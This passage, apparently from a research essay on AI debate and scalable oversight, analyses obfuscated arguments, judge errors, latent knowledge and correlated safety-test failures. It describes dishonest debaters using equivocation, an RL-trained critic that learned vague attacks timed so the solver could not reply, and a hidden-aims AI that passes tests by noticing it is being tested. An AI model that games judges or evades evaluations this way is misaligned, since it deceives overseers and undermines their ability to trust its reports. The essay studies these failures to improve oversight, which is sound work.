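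Equivocation fits neither failure well. A dishonest debater can use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere, so that every leaf is true but the conclusion is false. A critic might locate the problem easily, and a judge who saw both subclaims might confirm it, but a judge who sees only one leaf at a time can't, and even M would miss it.

### Debates that allow for mistaken judges

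In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for a debate that still works if judges are wrong about a small share of questions and nobody knows which ones. Irving lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, choose a set containing at most a share ε (epsilon) of all questions. Whenever one of them comes up, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other. If Alice can still win, her argument would survive any set of judging errors of that size.

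Suppose Alice claims that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 do. If ε is 10% and we count only the questions about these 60 studies, Bob can change six answers. Alice still has 34 studies and wins. But if we count all the questions people normally answer, these 60 are a tiny share, so Bob can change all 60 answers. A commenter raised this objection with an example from computer science, and doubted that Alice could win such debates unless she could prove her claim without the judge's help.

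Counting only the questions that come up in debates has a different problem, because judges may be wrong about a much larger share of these than of ordinary questions. Suppose they are wrong about 1% of a million ordinary questions. Trained debaters could learn to steer every debate towards those 10,000, and the judges would always be wrong. Irving therefore wants to know the error rate on the questions that debates produce. When the commenter asked how to measure it, the reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could provide better answers to compare with. Alternatively, researchers could raise ε until the AI stopped making useful progress, and then lower it a little.

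Irving's result assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. He is less sure what happens without this assumption, because Bob could then choose only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. In practice, Bob would have to know something about where judges go wrong, so even a method for coping with the judge's mistakes depends on what a critic can find.

### Knowledge that comes without checkable steps

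The best argument for a common cause begins with how experts know things. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check.

Suppose an AI designs a protein as a medicine, and a critic trained on many known proteins predicts that it will fold into the wrong shape. The critic can say that the loop near position 80 will bend inward, but a judge who has not seen thousands of proteins can't confirm this. A patient judge could check an argument based on the forces between the atoms, one force at a time, but the critic never calculated those forces. If a dishonest designer presents such a calculation with a mistake in it, the critic can tell that the result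 is wrong but may not be able to find the mistake among the many thousands of steps.

The same knowledge has now led to both failures. The critic reaches the verifiable-flaw ceiling if it states what it has learned. If it instead argues in steps the judge can follow, it has to search an argument for the flaw, and its knowledge doesn't help with that search.

Barnes and Christiano describe a similar split between two versions of the problem. In one, the limit is on the critic's search, because every argument that a person could follow is so long that the model couldn't find an error in it. In the other, the limit is on what the judge can confirm, because the model could find any error in a suitable argument but can't convince the judge that it could.

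Buhl and colleagues discuss this kind of knowledge twice in their safety case. They warn that training may take too long, because turning learned rules of thumb into deductive arguments could require very large argument trees. They also warn that M may be unable to establish some truths that people know only from experience, such as which research plans are promising.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) take the argument further in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI might choose a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake. The camera would still show a diamond, but the AI would need to know about the swap to predict the picture correctly. They ask how to train the AI to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there.

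People can give the AI practice questions about simple situations where they know the answer. An AI that reports what it knows would answer all of these correctly, but so would an AI that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools the person, which is when the answer matters.

Christiano and colleagues then assume that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope, so that AI assistants can do science and explain their results honestly. They argue that this may still not be enough, because "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts their numbers little by little to reduce their errors. A model may learn something this way with far less computing power than an assistant would need to discover and explain it. The paper's example is a future version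 of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes. Training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does could take much more computing power.

Their report mentions obfuscated arguments only in a footnote listing work on obstacles to debate and related methods. Christiano had helped discover the problem, but by then he thought the worst difficulties were those that remain even if such methods succeed. If he is right, learned knowledge is a deeper problem than obfuscation, and solving obfuscation would not remove it.

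### Where the common cause is missing

Learned knowledge can't explain every case. In the dispute over RSA-2048, the honest debater knows from a primality test, whose proof is short and explicit, that the number has factors. This knowledge doesn't come from experience, yet the debater can't find the false step in the other side's argument.

The ceiling can also appear when the critic has put the whole objection into words. Scholze and Stix wrote down their objection to Mochizuki's proof, and other specialists can follow it, but outsiders would need years of training to confirm it. The backlog of software vulnerabilities exists simply because too few skilled people have time to check the reports.

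Learned knowledge can also cause neither failure. A strong Go player often can't explain why a move is good, but can show it by playing the rest of the game, after which anyone who knows the rules can count the score. Buhl and colleagues use Go to explain why one path through a debate can be informative even though it leaves out all the others. One path is informative in Go because the player's intuition helps with every move, as well as with judging who is winning.

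In the physics debates, by contrast, knowing that the streetcar keeps its speed did little to help debaters choose which half of a misleading argument to attack. So learned knowledge leads to obfuscation when it gives the critic the answer but no guidance about the steps. This may be common in AI systems, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the possible common cause as a separate problem. It has separate headings for human biases and for reasons that an AI can't put into words, and it lists obfuscated arguments among the problems that debate research still has to solve.

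### Changing one party at a time

Another way to look for a common cause is to improve only the critic or only the judge and see which failure goes away.

Suppose the critic has unlimited computing power and the judge stays the same. The critic could factor RSA-2048 or check every branch of an argument about a streetcar, so obfuscation would disappear. It would also know whether Mochizuki's argument works. But if it could only write a single critique, outsiders could judge that critique no better than they can judge Scholze and Stix's report.

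The ceiling remains here only because the critic has to stop after one critique. If it can answer replies, it can keep splitting the dispute until it reaches something the judge can decide, as in the original theory of debate. It might also find a certificate, such as a proof that a computer can check. That leaves questions where the judge gets even the smallest subclaims wrong, and questions, such as matters of taste, that never reduce to anything the judge can settle.

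If the critic stays the same but the judge never misjudges a flaw that someone has located, the ceiling disappears. In the debate about RSA-2048, however, the critic still has no factor to show the judge.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes, in its guarantees, between how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge checks one step at random. If the judge recognizes a false step 80% of the time, the chance of catching the error is 0.08%. A perfect judge raises it only to 0.1%, because a random check nearly always lands on a true step.

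This also has an exception, since a judge with enough time could check every step without waiting for the critic. At one step per second, checking an argument with 1,048,576 steps would take about twelve days, but 2^60 steps would take about 37 billion years, so even a perfect judge needs a critic for the longest arguments. The judge might also confirm that a whole argument is of an unreliable kind, which could defeat it without anyone finding the false step.

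| What changes | Obfuscated arguments | Flaws the judge can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited critic, one critique | disappear | mostly remain |
| Unlimited critic, many exchanges | disappear | remain where the judge can't decide the leaves |
| Perfect judge, few checks | mostly remain | disappear |
| Perfect judge, unlimited checks | disappear | disappear |

The first and third rows show that we can remove either failure without removing the other, so they are different failures. They could still have a common cause, because a remedy can remove one effect of a cause and leave another in place. In the protein example, the critic's way of knowing causes both failures. The RSA-2048 example has no such shared cause, because the critic there could explain everything it knew.

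### False accusations and vague doubts

The judge's position is similar in both failures, because each has a dishonest counterpart that looks the same.

In the file function from earlier, another program could swap the file between the check and the opening. An honest critic points to the two lines of code where this can happen. A dishonest critic could make the same accusation against a function that opens the file and then checks the opened file, so a swap makes no difference. A judge who doesn't understand programs that run side by side sees two specific accusations and has no reason to believe one over the other.

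When an argument is obfuscated, honest and dishonest critics can both say only that there must be an error somewhere, as in the debate over RSA-2048.

AI critics can learn to make vague complaints of this kind. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift* (2026) describes a critic that learned to attack both correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. For example, it would complain that a solution did not meet the standard of a complete proof. In debates where it spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct first, then attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

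Those solutions were short enough for a more careful judge to check line by line. If they had been a million lines long, an honest critic of a wrong solution might have been no more specific than the dishonest critic was.

The judge needs to learn different things in the two situations. The code the critic pointed to contains everything that separates the real file-swapping flaw from the invented one. A judge who learned more about such programs, or ran a good test, would accept more true accusations and fewer false ones, so each verdict would be more informative.

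The judge needs to know whether the critic would have found an error in a long argument if there were one. That depends on the critic's abilities as well as on the argument, so learning more about the individual steps hardly helps.

### A flaw that is hard to find and hard to confirm

Some flaws cause both problems at once. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which AI agents research how to make the next generation of AI safe. The agents and their human colleagues combine the results to estimate the chance that the new AI is secretly pursuing its own aims. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to deceive anyone.

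Suppose the estimate draws on 400 research results, ten of which are tests that the new AI passed. Each test would miss a dangerous AI 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But suppose every test relies on the AI not noticing that it is being tested. If a dangerous AI would notice 10% of the time, and would then pass all ten tests, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10%.

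Each of the ten reports can be correct about its own test. The error is in multiplying their probabilities as if the tests were independent, and a critic has to notice that the results are connected to find it. There are 79,800 pairs among 400 results, and a connection may involve more than two results. It may also come from something that none of the reports mentions, such as training data that all the agents share.

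Once the critic has found the shared assumption, the judge has to decide how much it matters. Experts may disagree about how often a dangerous AI would notice a test, and nobody can safely settle the question by releasing the AI. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human researchers share biases too, so asking more of them may not help much.

If the critic locates 5% of errors like this and the judge confirms 10% of those, the chance that an error is both located and confirmed is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

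| Repair | Located | Confirmed if located | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Much better critic | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Much better judge | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The better critic makes an error 18 times as likely to be exposed, and the better judge makes it 9 times as likely, but either repair alone still leaves more than 90% of the errors unexposed.

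Debate may not help much with this kind of error. If Alice divides the estimate into a claim about each test, each claim can be true, and the judge at the leaf won't see the connection between the tests. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can allow for the connection by giving a probability to every combination of outcomes, but only if he knows about it and there are few subclaims. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine evidence that may fail together.

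Training on human approval can also make the remaining errors harder to expose. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, it discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they are least likely to notice. Suppose an AI's research contains 1,000 errors before this training: 250 that are easy to find and confirm, 250 that are only hard to find, 250 that are only hard to confirm, and 250 that are hard to find and hard to confirm. Training first removes the 250 easy ones. With a much better critic, it could also remove the 250 that are only hard to find. The judge couldn't confirm any of the other 500 even if the critic pointed them out, so they would remain.
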